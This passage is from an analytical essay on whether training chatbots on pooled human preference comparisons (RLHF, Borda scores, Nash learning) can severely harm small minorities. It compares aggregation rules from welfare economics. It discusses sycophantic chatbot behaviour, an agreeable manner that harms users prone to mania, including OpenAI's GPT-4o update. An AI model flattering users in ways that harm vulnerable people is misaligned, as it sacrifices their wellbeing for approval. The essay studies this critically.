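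This answer is hard to reconcile with the critic's best reply to Harsanyi. If five million people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, the chance that none of them dies is less than 1%. So if we should reject the agreeable manner because we know that someone will lose, it seems we should also refuse to let the five million take their risk. A critic who wants to permit driving may therefore have to permit the agreeable manner when every user is equally at risk.

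But equal risk is unusual. Suppose that 70 of the 10,000 users are prone to mania and that the seven victims will come from among them. Each of the 70 then has a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 units and can expect to lose about 99, while each of the other 9,930 users gains one. The total is the same as before, so summing still favours the agreeable manner. But unlike drivers with ordinary risks, the 70 can complain that they should expect to lose more than they gain. Everyday risk doesn't support that trade, although it does show that a critic can't simply forbid all exchanges of lives for convenience.

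### Equal concern and separate concern

Some utilitarians respond more directly to the charge that summing ignores the separateness of persons. R. M. Hare argued in 1985 that being concerned for someone means seeking his good, so being equally concerned for everyone means seeking everyone's good equally. This means giving equal weight to their interests, as Hare thought utilitarianism does. On this view, someone can treat other people's interests as a prudent person treats his own and still recognize that they are separate people.

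Hare is right that a utilitarian can recognize that people are separate. But equal concern doesn't require summing. Leximin and prioritarianism also ignore who has which utility, but they disagree with utilitarians about how much a gain matters when it goes to someone who is badly off. A parent who moves to the city for the sake of a disabled child need not love the healthy one less. Hare can derive sum-ranking from equal concern only if equal gains always matter equally, which his opponents deny.

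In *Value Receptacles*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answers the common objection that utilitarians treat people as replaceable containers for well-being. He proposes token-pluralistic utilitarianism, in which each person's welfare is a separate good that we should want for its own sake. On this view, we should feel torn if we can save only one of two strangers, whereas we would be largely indifferent between a $20 bill and two tens. We can weigh the strangers' interests against each other and still regret the loss of the one we don't save.

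Chappell (2025), in *Separate people have independent value*, argues that only views that add up harms value each person independently. Someone who wants fudge and chocolate, but would be satisfied with either, may only want something sweet, while someone who wants each for its own sake would rather have both. Likewise, someone who cares about five people independently must think it worse if all five suffer than if one does. Chappell contrasts Amy, who wants each person to flourish, with Jim, who wants only the worst-off position to be as good as possible and so stops caring about a person's suffering as soon as he finds somebody worse off.

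This argument is strong against maximin but weaker against other rivals of sum-ranking. Prioritarians care about each person's welfare separately and add up the results. Supporters of leximin also want every person to do better, other things being equal, although Chappell would object that they let one person's misfortune reduce the importance of another's. And having a separate concern for each person doesn't imply that enough small concerns must outweigh a large one. I can want a hundred small comforts, each for its own sake, and think that together they matter less than my child's life.

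*Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons* (Chappell, 2018) quotes an objection from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who says the worry was always about what we ought to do, not about attitudes, and that Chappell's theory can recommend the same acts as cruder forms of utilitarianism. I think this is the critic's best answer, because a developer who followed Chappell would regret what happened to each of the seven users and still release the agreeable manner. Chappell accepts that many philosophers use "separateness of persons" for the claim that no number of small benefits can outweigh a large harm. He thinks that claim is false, but his account of separate concern doesn't refute it.

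### Summing without totals

Gustafsson (2021), in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*, tries to reach utilitarian verdicts without comparing one group's combined well-being with anyone else's. He relies on four principles: (1) swapping two people's positions leaves an outcome equally good; (2) an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses; (3) betterness is transitive; and (4) whether two outcomes are equally good depends only on how much each person gains or loses between them, whatever level they start from.

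His example compares an outcome in which one person gets 4 units with an outcome in which two others get 3 each:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 |

F and G are equally good, because they differ only by a swap between persons 1 and 2. In moving from A to E, person 1 loses two units and person 2 gains two, just as in moving from F to G, so A and E are equally good. E and G are equally good because they differ only by a swap between persons 1 and 3. D is better than G because persons 2 and 3 gain and nobody loses. By transitivity, D is better than A. Gustafsson proves that for any fixed, finite population of at least two people, these principles always give the same ranking as the sum, even with a slightly weaker version of the second principle.

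The proof is sound, but it relies heavily on the principle about gains and losses. That principle makes A, where one person has everything, as good as E, where two people share. A prioritarian or a supporter of leximin would say that E is better, and Gustafsson admits that the principle is controversial among egalitarians. Someone who compares complaints one by one, looking only at the size of each loss, can accept the principle and every step before the last. But when she compares A and D directly, she prefers A, because person 1 loses 4 units if we choose D, while nobody loses more than 3 if we choose A. She therefore has to reject transitivity, as she did with Norcross's chain.

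The argument may also still rely on aggregation. Wu, in *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, points out that we can replace sums with differences. For example, we could find out whether an atlas weighs more than a backpack, a cat and a dog together by subtracting their weights from the atlas's one at a time, without ever writing down a total. Gustafsson replies that critics object to totals in the justification of a verdict, and that his justification contains none. Even so, the person who loses 4 units has little reason to care how the argument was written, and if her complaint is that nobody else had as much to lose, the argument doesn't answer it.

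### Numbers too large to imagine

The last reply is that our intuitions fail with very large numbers. We picture much the same thing when we hear "a million people" and "a trillion people", although the second group is a million times larger. If we could take in the difference, the utilitarian says, we would see that a tiny loss to enough people is a disaster. Our feeling that the size of the audience doesn't matter when Jones is in pain would then result from the limits of our imagination.

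People have trouble grasping very large numbers, so we shouldn't put much trust in a reaction to a case with trillions of victims. But the unreliability of that reaction is not evidence for summing. The same doubt applies to Norcross's chain, whose steps require us to compare a million broken legs with ten billion headaches.

Wu offers a more direct answer. He imagines a googol people, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, who each wait a few extra minutes for a show to start. Nobody needs rescuing, and the show is late only because a stage manager was chatting and forgot to call the conductor. If small losses added up, this carelessness would be one of the worst things that ever happened. It strikes Wu as unprofessional and not very important. He concedes that some intuitions favor summing, since a thousand deaths seem disastrous in a way that one death may not. A utilitarian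 can also reply that Wu's reaction relies on the same weak imagination.

For reward models, critics have a better answer, which is that the number of victims usually grows with the number of beneficiaries. If a chatbot with 800 million users affected them in the same proportions as in the example, about 799 million people would gain one unit each and 560,000 would lose 1,000. Nobody can picture either group, but the ratio between them is still 9,993 to seven, so we can judge the trade by thinking about 10,000 people.

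## Can training on pooled comparisons severely harm a minority?

Trading seven severe losses for 9,993 small gains depends on adding up utilities. Fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons is closer to counting votes, so it can permit some harms that summing would forbid, as well as harms that summing also permits.

### What the fitted scores add up

A Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores if it is fitted to unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs and can give each response any score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for annotators whose preferences differ. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and credit Anderson and colleagues with the theorem in nearly its present form.

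To prove it, fix a prompt and let P(y, z) be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response y to response z. The model predicts this chance as σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula.

1. Raising r(y) slightly changes the training loss in proportion to the average, over all alternatives z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z).
2. At the best fit no small change helps, so that average is zero. The average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) therefore equals the average of P(y, z), which is y's Borda score.
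3. The average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) rises with r(y), and it depends on r(y) in the same way for every response. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

When people answer consistently, we can also calculate a response's Borda score from their rankings. The score is the share of the alternatives that each person ranks below the response, averaged over people. Pooling therefore adds up places in rankings across people. A response that ruins someone's life lowers her contribution to the score by at most the distance from the top of her ranking to the bottom, and a response she finds slightly dull lowers it just as much if it comes last.

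The result changes if developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the model. Halpern and colleagues note that this yields the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Borda and Copeland choose different winners. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins seven of its ten individual comparisons, blue wins six of ten and green two of ten, so Borda puts red first. But blue beats each of the others by three votes to two, so Copeland puts blue first.

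Real reward models only approximate either rule. They compute scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second. More detailed features don't solve every problem. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider a cycle in which two-thirds of comparisons favour response A over B, two-thirds favour B over C, and two-thirds favour C over A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, and finer features can expose more such cycles by separating responses the model had treated as the same.

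### Ninety people against ten

Suppose a system can answer a prompt in manner A or manner B. Ninety people have a utility of 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B, so each gains 0.1 from A. Ten other people have a utility of 0 under A. We can compare two versions of this case that differ only in the ten people's utility under B.

| | Each of the ninety | Each of the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 81 |
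| B, if the ten lose 0.8 from A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 |
| B, if the ten lose 1.0 from A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 82 |

In the first version, the ninety gain 9 units in total and the ten lose 8, so summing favours A and permits the harm, as in the old objection. In the second version, the ten lose 10 units in total, so summing favours B.

To see what pooling would favour, we need to know how people make comparisons. Suppose each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry model of her own, so that she prefers A with probability σ(β × her gain from A). Researchers call β the temperature, although here a higher temperature makes choices more predictable. At a temperature of 5, each of the ninety picks A about 62.2% of the time, while each of the ten picks it 0.7% of the time in the second version. The share of pooled comparisons that A wins is

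0.9 × 0.622 + 0.1 × 0.007 ≈ 0.56.

With only two options, the one that wins more than half the comparisons has the higher Borda score. Pooling therefore favours A, which allows a harm that summing would rule out. It also favours A in the first version by almost the same margin, because increasing the loss of each of the ten from 0.8 to 1.0 reduces A's share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

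A still larger loss would make almost no difference, because the ten already choose B nearly every time. At this temperature, a group smaller than about a fifth of the annotators can't stop A from winning, however much its members would lose. If we summed utilities instead, a group of just over 9% could stop A if each member lost 1.0.

More careful annotators make the problem worse. At a temperature of 1, people choose almost at random between options that are close in utility, and A wins 49.9% of comparisons, so pooling narrowly favours B. At a temperature of 20, where people choose more consistently, A wins 79%. Because σ is nearly a straight line around zero, very inconsistent people choose an option with a probability that rises roughly in proportion to how much they gain from it, so their choices reflect the strength of their preferences. When people answer reliably, they reject a slightly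 harmful option almost as often as a severely harmful one, so the comparisons barely distinguish the two.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options, A and B, and people who always choose what is better for them. In one population, half the people gain 3 units of utility from B relative to A and half lose 1. In another, half gain 1 and half lose 3. The comparisons split evenly in both populations, but choosing B over A raises average utility by 1 in the first and lowers it by 1 in the second. No method that uses only the pooled comparisons can identify the option with higher average utility in both populations, although asking each person more than one question can sometimes supply the missing information.

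These examples also assume that the reward model can't distinguish the groups. A reward model scores responses to a particular prompt, so if the ten describe their situation in the prompt, it can learn to score B higher for them and A higher for everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgments but isn't among the model's inputs. The trade arises only when what distinguishes the ten is hidden in this way, as it might be when someone in a manic episode asks an ordinary question about money.

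### From a narrow lead to a dominant answer

How often the ten would still get B depends on the last step of RLHF, which trains the system against the fitted scores. The lead of 56% to 44% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24. If the starting model is equally likely to answer in either manner, and λ is the weight of the penalty for departing from it, the ideal result of training is as follows.

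| λ | Share of answers in manner A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

At λ = 1, the system reproduces the split among annotators. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that users ask the same mix of questions as annotators judged. If the system chooses between responses with the probabilities that its fitted scores imply, each person does as well on average as if the system had answered each question by following a randomly chosen annotator. With stronger optimisation, the majority's preferred response dominates. The result is more extreme if developers take a majority vote first, because every label then favours A.

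Halpern and colleagues call the resulting loss of variety "preference collapse". They cite studies in which fine-tuning amplified majority views and made a model's responses less diverse. A developer can limit the effect by keeping λ large, but this keeps the system closer to its starting model, which may have its own faults and which no one chose for its fairness to minorities.

### How much average utility can pooling lose?

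In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how far training on comparisons can fall short of maximising average utility. They measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method delivers. A method with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half of the best achievable average. As in the example, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person compares responses according to their own Bradley–Terry model with temperature β.

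Besides RLHF, Maura-Rivero and colleagues study Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't give each response a single score. It treats training as a game between two systems that answer the same prompt, where a system wins if people prefer its answer. Training looks for a system that wins at least half the time against any opponent. They prove that this approximates maximal lotteries, an older voting method. If one response beats every other by a majority, the method always gives that response. If majorities form a cycle, as when three people rank three colours in rotating orders, it spreads probability across the responses instead of arbitrarily picking one.

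For large β, the bounds are roughly these:

| Method | No limit on departing from the starting model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |

The exact bound on Nash learning's distortion is (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), where β is the temperature. Gölz and colleagues suggest a temperature of about 4.6, at which a person choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the worst 1% of the time. Nash learning then has a distortion of about 2.34, so it always delivers at least 43% of the best achievable average. For RLHF without a limit, their upper bound on distortion at that temperature is about 5.5.

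The proof that no method can do better uses a minority with a great deal at stake. A small group gets a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special response and a tiny utility from each of the others. If the group is the right size, every response wins exactly half its comparisons, so nobody can identify the special one from the data. With a temperature of 5 and a tiny utility of 0.01, the minority is about 2.5% of the population. The special response then has an average utility of 0.025, about two and a half times that of each other response, which is just under 0.01. Since a method can do no better than guess which response is special, it will usually choose one of the others.

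The exponential bound for RLHF comes from a case where pooling favours a tiny minority over the majority. Most people like response c best, a slightly and b not at all, while the minority likes only b. Nearly all the comparisons are against c, but the starting model almost never gives c, so training can effectively only choose between a and b. Both lose to c so often that the majority's slight preference for a hardly shows, and the minority's choices put b ahead. At a temperature of 5, a minority of 2.5% is enough, even though a has almost eight times b's average utility. If the pairs are also chosen in a correlated way, such as by comparing certain responses mainly with each other, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

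But a bound on average utility implies very little about the worst off. In the second version of the example, the average utility is 0.81 under A and 0.82 under B. Choosing A lowers the average by about 1%, well within any of these bounds, but gives ten people the worst possible outcome instead of the best. In the first version, a method with no distortion would have to choose A. Nash learning chooses A every time in both versions, because A wins 56% of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues say that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient, and leave open how to extend their model to fairness.

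### When pooling protects minorities

Borda scores often favour responses that almost everyone can accept, which is an advantage over both summing and majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options, though they use it to show how Borda scores differ from the sum.

| | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
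| First option | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Second option | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Third option | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

The first option has the highest average and beats each of the others by a majority, but it leaves 40% of people with nothing. Borda favours the second, which leaves nobody below 1. Maximin would go further and choose the third. Similarly, in the colour example, red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people out of five, so someone worried about outvoted minorities may prefer Borda's answer to the majority's. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual complaint that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones, but a bland answer may be what we want when the distinctive one would badly harm someone.

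Borda can even protect the ten. Suppose everyone now answers consistently, and there are nine other responses besides A and B. The ninety rank A first, B second and the rest below. The ten rank B first, then the other nine, and A last. If a response gets a point each time a person ranks it above another, A gets 90 × 10 = 900 points and B gets 90 × 9 + 10 × 10 = 910. B wins because the ten put it ten places above A, while the ninety put A only one place above B. The number of places between two responses roughly indicates how strongly people feel.

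But A would win if there were seven other responses instead of nine. The protection therefore depends on which alternatives the annotators happen to see. The nine could all be paraphrases of one answer, and the number of paraphrases should not determine whether the ten get B. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that adding near-copies of a response can substantially change the scores of unrelated ones. Procaccia and colleagues also propose giving less weight to responses that resemble many others, but developers would then have to decide when two responses count as similar.

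Borda's neglect of intensity can also be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to people with the most extreme preferences. If an accurate answer about vaccines would intensely upset a few fanatics, a rule that gave full weight to their distress might withhold the answer from everyone else. Limiting how much any one person's preference can count protects against this, but the same limit leaves people with serious needs exposed to harm.

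### Averaging values instead of comparisons

A developer might hope to treat minorities better by learning each person's values separately and then averaging them. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this method for driverless cars, using data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a car should spare in a crash. In their model, each person gives weights to features of the outcome, such as the victims' ages, and the car uses the average weights.

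Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, test the idea on an invented population with a majority and a minority, each of which agrees internally. They measure how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow, the angle between the arrows is larger when the groups disagree more often. A minority that makes up 30% of the population wins about 26% of disputed cases when the arrows are at a right angle, but only about an eighth when the angle is 150 degrees. So the minority gets less than its proportionate share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

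These figures assume that everyone reports honestly. If people can misreport their weights, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction from the minority and bring the average back to exactly what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case whenever there is a stable outcome, meaning one in which neither group could do better by changing its report. If the groups are nearly opposed and close in size, there is no stable outcome. Under Borda, too, annotators can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

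Choosing one person at random and following her preferences gives each group a chance of deciding in proportion to its size, and removes any reason to lie about preferences. But if seven people in 10,000 would suffer severe harm, this method protects them only seven times in 10,000. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that its average utility can fall arbitrarily far below the best achievable. The worst case is again a small group with a very strong preference that the majority weakly opposes.

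Feffer and colleagues count disputes won rather than utility lost, so their results don't show how badly the minority fares. It also isn't always legitimate for a group to win its disputes. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and in some areas the majority holds it. A model that averages moral judgments from such a population could learn the prejudice. Measuring preference strength more accurately wouldn't solve this if people felt strongly about their prejudices.

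### People nobody asks

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. The company trains the chatbot on comparisons from all its customers, including the low-income students, and the chatbot mentions the grant less often as a result. Most users are slightly better off, but some low-income students don't learn how they could afford college. Adding up the benefits and harms to all students would favour mentioning the grant, because it matters so much to low-income students and bothers the others so little.

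Few of the customers are low-income students, which the company could correct by recruiting more of them or giving their answers more weight. But the comparisons also don't show how much the grant matters to them, so fair representation might not be enough. In the example with ninety people and ten, A wins 62% of comparisons if nobody asks the ten and 56% if they take part in proportion to their numbers. To change the result, the developer would have to count each of their answers about 2.25 times, and would first have to identify them.

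If none of the ten are annotators, no rule for combining the annotators' own interests can protect them. Maximin would favour A, because the worst-off annotator has a utility of 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B. MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group of annotators, would also favour A. As Wojtowicz and colleagues note, choosing who supplies the comparisons determines how much weight each person has. Many stakeholders have no weight, such as a woman whose former partner asks a chatbot how to track her phone.

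Annotators can still protect absent people if they judge on others' behalf. For the public dataset HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked annotators to compare some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An annotator who marks down instructions for stalking is considering other people's interests rather than her own. The examples above treat each comparison as evidence of what is best for the annotator herself. Pooling is therefore safer than they suggest, as long as annotators recognise the harm and the developer asks them to consider it.

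### Evidence from real preferences

Proofs and invented populations show what pooling can do, but not how often it happens. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then measured how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one, using prompts that people had written to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

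| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness but still scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. This is good evidence that conflicting judgments don't cancel out as noise when a single score covers them. It is weaker evidence about minorities, because the conflict was between two instructions rather than two groups of people, and half the data came from each. The experiment also didn't test chatbots trained on the reward models.

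Wojtowicz and colleagues studied the effect on people more directly, using real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, crash dilemmas and chatbot responses. They estimated each person's utilities from her choices, then calculated how she would fare under different ways of combining everyone's preferences. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data would do worse under pooled RLHF than if the system picked between responses at random. But some would also do worse than random selection under exact summing, and under the method that follows one person chosen at random. So pooling isn't the only source of harm to minorities, and replacing Borda scores with a true sum would not remove that harm.

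Following a random person works worst when a small group cares intensely about something that the majority mildly opposes. In the same study, this situation did not generally arise in any of the four datasets. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in their strength. In the chatbot and crash data, they also disagreed on the direction. However, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated utilities from choices between short descriptions or pieces of text. Such choices can show that someone dislikes a response, but probably not that it would deprive her of a college education or worsen a manic episode. If people at risk of such harms are rare, a few thousand annotators may include hardly any of them.

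Neither study followed the users of a deployed system. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached real users, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because a manic user who clicked thumbs-up on the answers that harmed him wasn't outvoted. Giving his clicks more weight would have made the chatbot even more agreeable.

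## Which rules block the trade, and which only raise its price?

Replacing Borda scores with a true sum would still leave small minorities open to severe harm, so a developer who wants to protect them needs a different aggregation rule. We can compare the candidates on a case where everyone has a utility of 100 and a change would lower one person to 1 while raising everyone else to 101. The table shows how many people have to gain before the change counts as an improvement under each rule, with u standing for a person's utility. The higher the number, the more weight the rule gives to the one person's loss.

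| Rule | Ranks outcomes by | Gainers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-ranking | The total of u | 100 |
| Prioritarian sum with square roots | The total of √u | 181 |
| Ordinary Gini | A weighted total, with weights 1, 3, 5, … from the best off down | 199 |
| Nash welfare | The product of u, or the total of log u | 463 |
| Worst-tenth average | The average of u among the worst-off tenth | 1,000 |
| Prioritarian sum with reciprocals | The total of −1/u | 10,000 |
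| Geometric Gini | A weighted total, with weights 1, 2, 4, … from the best off down | No number is enough |
| Maximin | The lowest u | No number is enough |
| Leximin | The lowest u, then the next lowest in case of a tie, and so on | No number is enough |
| Sum with a floor of 20 | The total of u, among outcomes that leave nobody below 20 | No number is enough |

### Adding up transformed utilities

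Sum-ranking, Nash welfare and both prioritarian sums rank outcomes by g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ), where g is an increasing function. Sum-ranking uses g(u) = u. Prioritarian sums use a concave g, which rises more slowly at higher utilities.

Nash welfare, from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, multiplies people's utilities, which favours even outcomes. Written as a sum, it uses g(u) = log u. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are the same, but for each pair with one person from each half, the product of utilities is 4 under the first response and 3 under the second.

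Under any of these rules, the change in our case subtracts g(100) − g(1) for the loser and adds g(101) − g(100) for each gainer. It is an improvement if the number of gainers is greater than

[g(100) − g(1)] / [g(101) − g(100)].

- For the sum, this is 99/1 = 99, so 100 gainers are enough.
- For square roots, it is 9/0.04988 ≈ 180.4, so the price is 181.
- For Nash welfare, it is log(100)/log(1.01) ≈ 4.605/0.00995 ≈ 462.8, so the price is 463.
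- For reciprocals, the loss is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99 and each gain is 1/100 − 1/101 = 1/10,100. The ratio is 9,999, so the price is 10,000.

The numerator is finite as long as g(1) is, and the denominator is positive because g is increasing, so smaller gains raise the price but can't make it infinite. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, object to prioritarianism on the ground that trivial benefits to enough of the best off can still outweigh a significant benefit to the worst off. Prioritarianism and Nash welfare, which are non-additive only in the broad sense, would both leave Jones in pain if the football match had a large enough audience.

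A rule that only raises the number of small gains needed to outweigh a severe harm can still change the verdict in a particular case. In the earlier example with ninety people and ten, summing favoured manner A when each of the ten lost 0.8. Nash welfare rejects A there only because A leaves the ten at exactly 0, which makes the product zero. To avoid the zero, suppose that the ten fall from 1.0 to 0.2 instead. Summing still favours A, by 9 units to 8. In logarithms, the ninety gain 90 × log(0.9/0.8) ≈ 10.6 and the ten lose 10 × log(1.0/0.2) ≈ 16.1, so Nash welfare still rejects A. It would favour A if 137 people gained instead of ninety.

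### How high can the price go?

The power means form a family that contains several of these rules. For a number p, the power mean of a list of utilities is

((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

*Optimal Voting* (2026), which uses the power-mean family to evaluate voting rules, gives the ordinary average at p = 1 and Nash welfare at p = 0, where the formula becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1, the power mean gives the same ranking as the sum of −1/u. As p falls further, it approaches the lowest utility in the list, which is maximin. In our case, outweighing the harm takes 507,462 gainers at p = −2 and about 34 million at p = −3.

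We could therefore choose a function so steep that the trade would require more gainers than the number of people who will ever live. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, describe another family, the Kolm–Pollak rules, which rank outcomes by the total of −e^(−γu). These rules behave like the sum when γ is close to zero and like maximin when γ is very large. At γ = 1, our case requires about 1.6 × 10⁴³ gainers, which in practice blocks the trade.

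But the same steepness blocks trades that seem clearly worthwhile. Suppose someone at 50 would lose one unit, while other people at 100 would gain any amount. Since −e^(−u) never rises above zero, no gain to a person at 100 can add more than e^(−100) to the total. The loss subtracts e^(−49) − e^(−50), which is about 9 × 10²¹ times as much. So the one-unit loss outweighs any gains to eight billion people at 100.

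### Why keep the form of a sum?

Prioritarians have a reason to keep adding up g(u), because every rule that does so is separable, meaning that it ignores people who fare the same in both outcomes. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) call such rules additively separable in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. Without separability, which manner is better for a chatbot could depend on how well off people were in ancient Egypt.

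*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) appeals to separability in designing an objective for AI agents. The agent would try to increase people's power, measured by roughly how many different goals each person could reach. If x is that number, the version Heitzig and Potham suggest ranks situations at any one time by the sum of −1/x across people. They want to avoid concentrating power in a few people and to protect a person's "last" bit of power, where a bit is a choice between two goals.

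Taking away someone's last bit lowers x from 2 to 1, a loss of half a unit. Nobody who already has a bit could gain more than half a unit, even with unlimited power, so the gain to one such person can't justify the loss. The gains to two such people can, because if each goes from two goals to five, they gain 0.6 units in total.

A separable rule can refuse to accept a severe loss, however many small gains are offered in return. Leximin does this, and it is separable because people who fare the same in both outcomes never affect which one it prefers. Giving up separability also doesn't guarantee that a rule will block the trade, since rules with ordinary Gini weights are non-separable and still allow it.

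### Where is zero?

Nash welfare also depends on where we put the zero on the scale. If we add 900 to every utility in our case, the loser falls from 1,000 to 901 and the others rise from 1,000 to 1,001. The gains and losses are the same, so the sum still needs 100 gainers to outweigh the loss, but Nash welfare needs only 105 instead of 463. The total of −1/u is even more sensitive, since the number of gainers it needs drops from 10,000 to 110. These rules protect people who are close to zero, so they protect the loser only if zero is close to where he ends up.

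In bargaining, zero is what each person gets if the parties fail to agree. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, accordingly multiply people's gains over a status quo, and note that this definition does not rank outcomes that leave anyone at or below the status quo. If the status quo in our case is everyone's starting position, the change puts one person below it, so Nash welfare does not rank the result. We could treat unranked outcomes as forbidden, but then the status quo would act as a floor.

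If one person's welfare is exactly zero, the product is zero however well everyone else does. *GTAlign* (2025), which trains language models, uses this as a safeguard. It scores a conversation by √(U × L), where U is the user's welfare and L is a measure of the model's welfare, so that neglecting either side sharply lowers the score. It also requires the score to rise whenever one side gains and the other doesn't lose, but the formula fails this requirement at zero, because if U is 0, doubling L leaves the score at 0. In a large population, if no option could lift one particular person above zero, every option would score zero and the rule couldn't rank them.

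The protection disappears just above zero. If the loser in our case fell to 0.01 instead of 1, it would take 926 gainers to outweigh the loss under Nash welfare, only twice as many as before. The zero on a reward model's scale is also arbitrary, so it doesn't mark a meaningful threshold.

### Weights that depend on rank

Generalized Gini rules leave utilities as they are and weight people by their position. If u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility, u₍₂₎ the next lowest and so on, they rank outcomes by

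w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎,

where no one has a larger weight than someone worse off. d’Aspremont and Gevers allow weights of zero for everyone except the worst off, which makes the family very broad. Equal weights give the sum, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives maximin. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose Gini weights for systems that serve several users because summing can greatly reduce some users' utility, while maximin often leads to inefficient results.

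In a group of n people, ordinary Gini weights are 1 for the best off, 3 for the second best off, 5 for the third, and so on up to 2n − 1 for the worst off. The Gini total divided by n² is the average we would get if we repeatedly picked two people at random, possibly the same person twice, and noted the lower of their two utilities.

If N people gain, the loser in our case has a weight of 2N + 1 and the gainers' weights add up to N², so the change is an improvement if N² > 99 × (2N + 1). The rule rejects the change with 198 gainers (39,204 against 39,303) and accepts it with 199 (39,601 against 39,501). Ordinary Gini is non-additive in the strict sense, but it requires only about twice as many gainers as the sum does. In a large population, a random pair will seldom include the loser, and almost every pair without the loser has gained.

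The worst-tenth average gives equal weight to everyone in the worst-off tenth and none to anyone else. In a population of n, that tenth consists of the loser, who has lost 99 units, and n/10 − 1 others, who have each gained one. The average rises when n/10 exceeds 100, so the population must exceed 1,000. (At 1,001 people, the tenth contains 100.1 people, so the person on the boundary counts as a tenth of a person.) This threshold is ten times the one for the sum because only a tenth of the population counts.

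This reverses the verdict in the chatbot example if all 10,000 users start at the same level. Among the worst-off 1,000 users under the agreeable manner, seven lose 7,000 units in total and the other 993 gain one each, so the rule favours the blunt manner. It would favour the agreeable manner if fewer than about one user in 10,000 suffered the loss. The rule's obvious weakness is that gains and losses outside the worst-off tenth don't count, however large. There is also no special reason to choose a tenth rather than a fifth or a twentieth.

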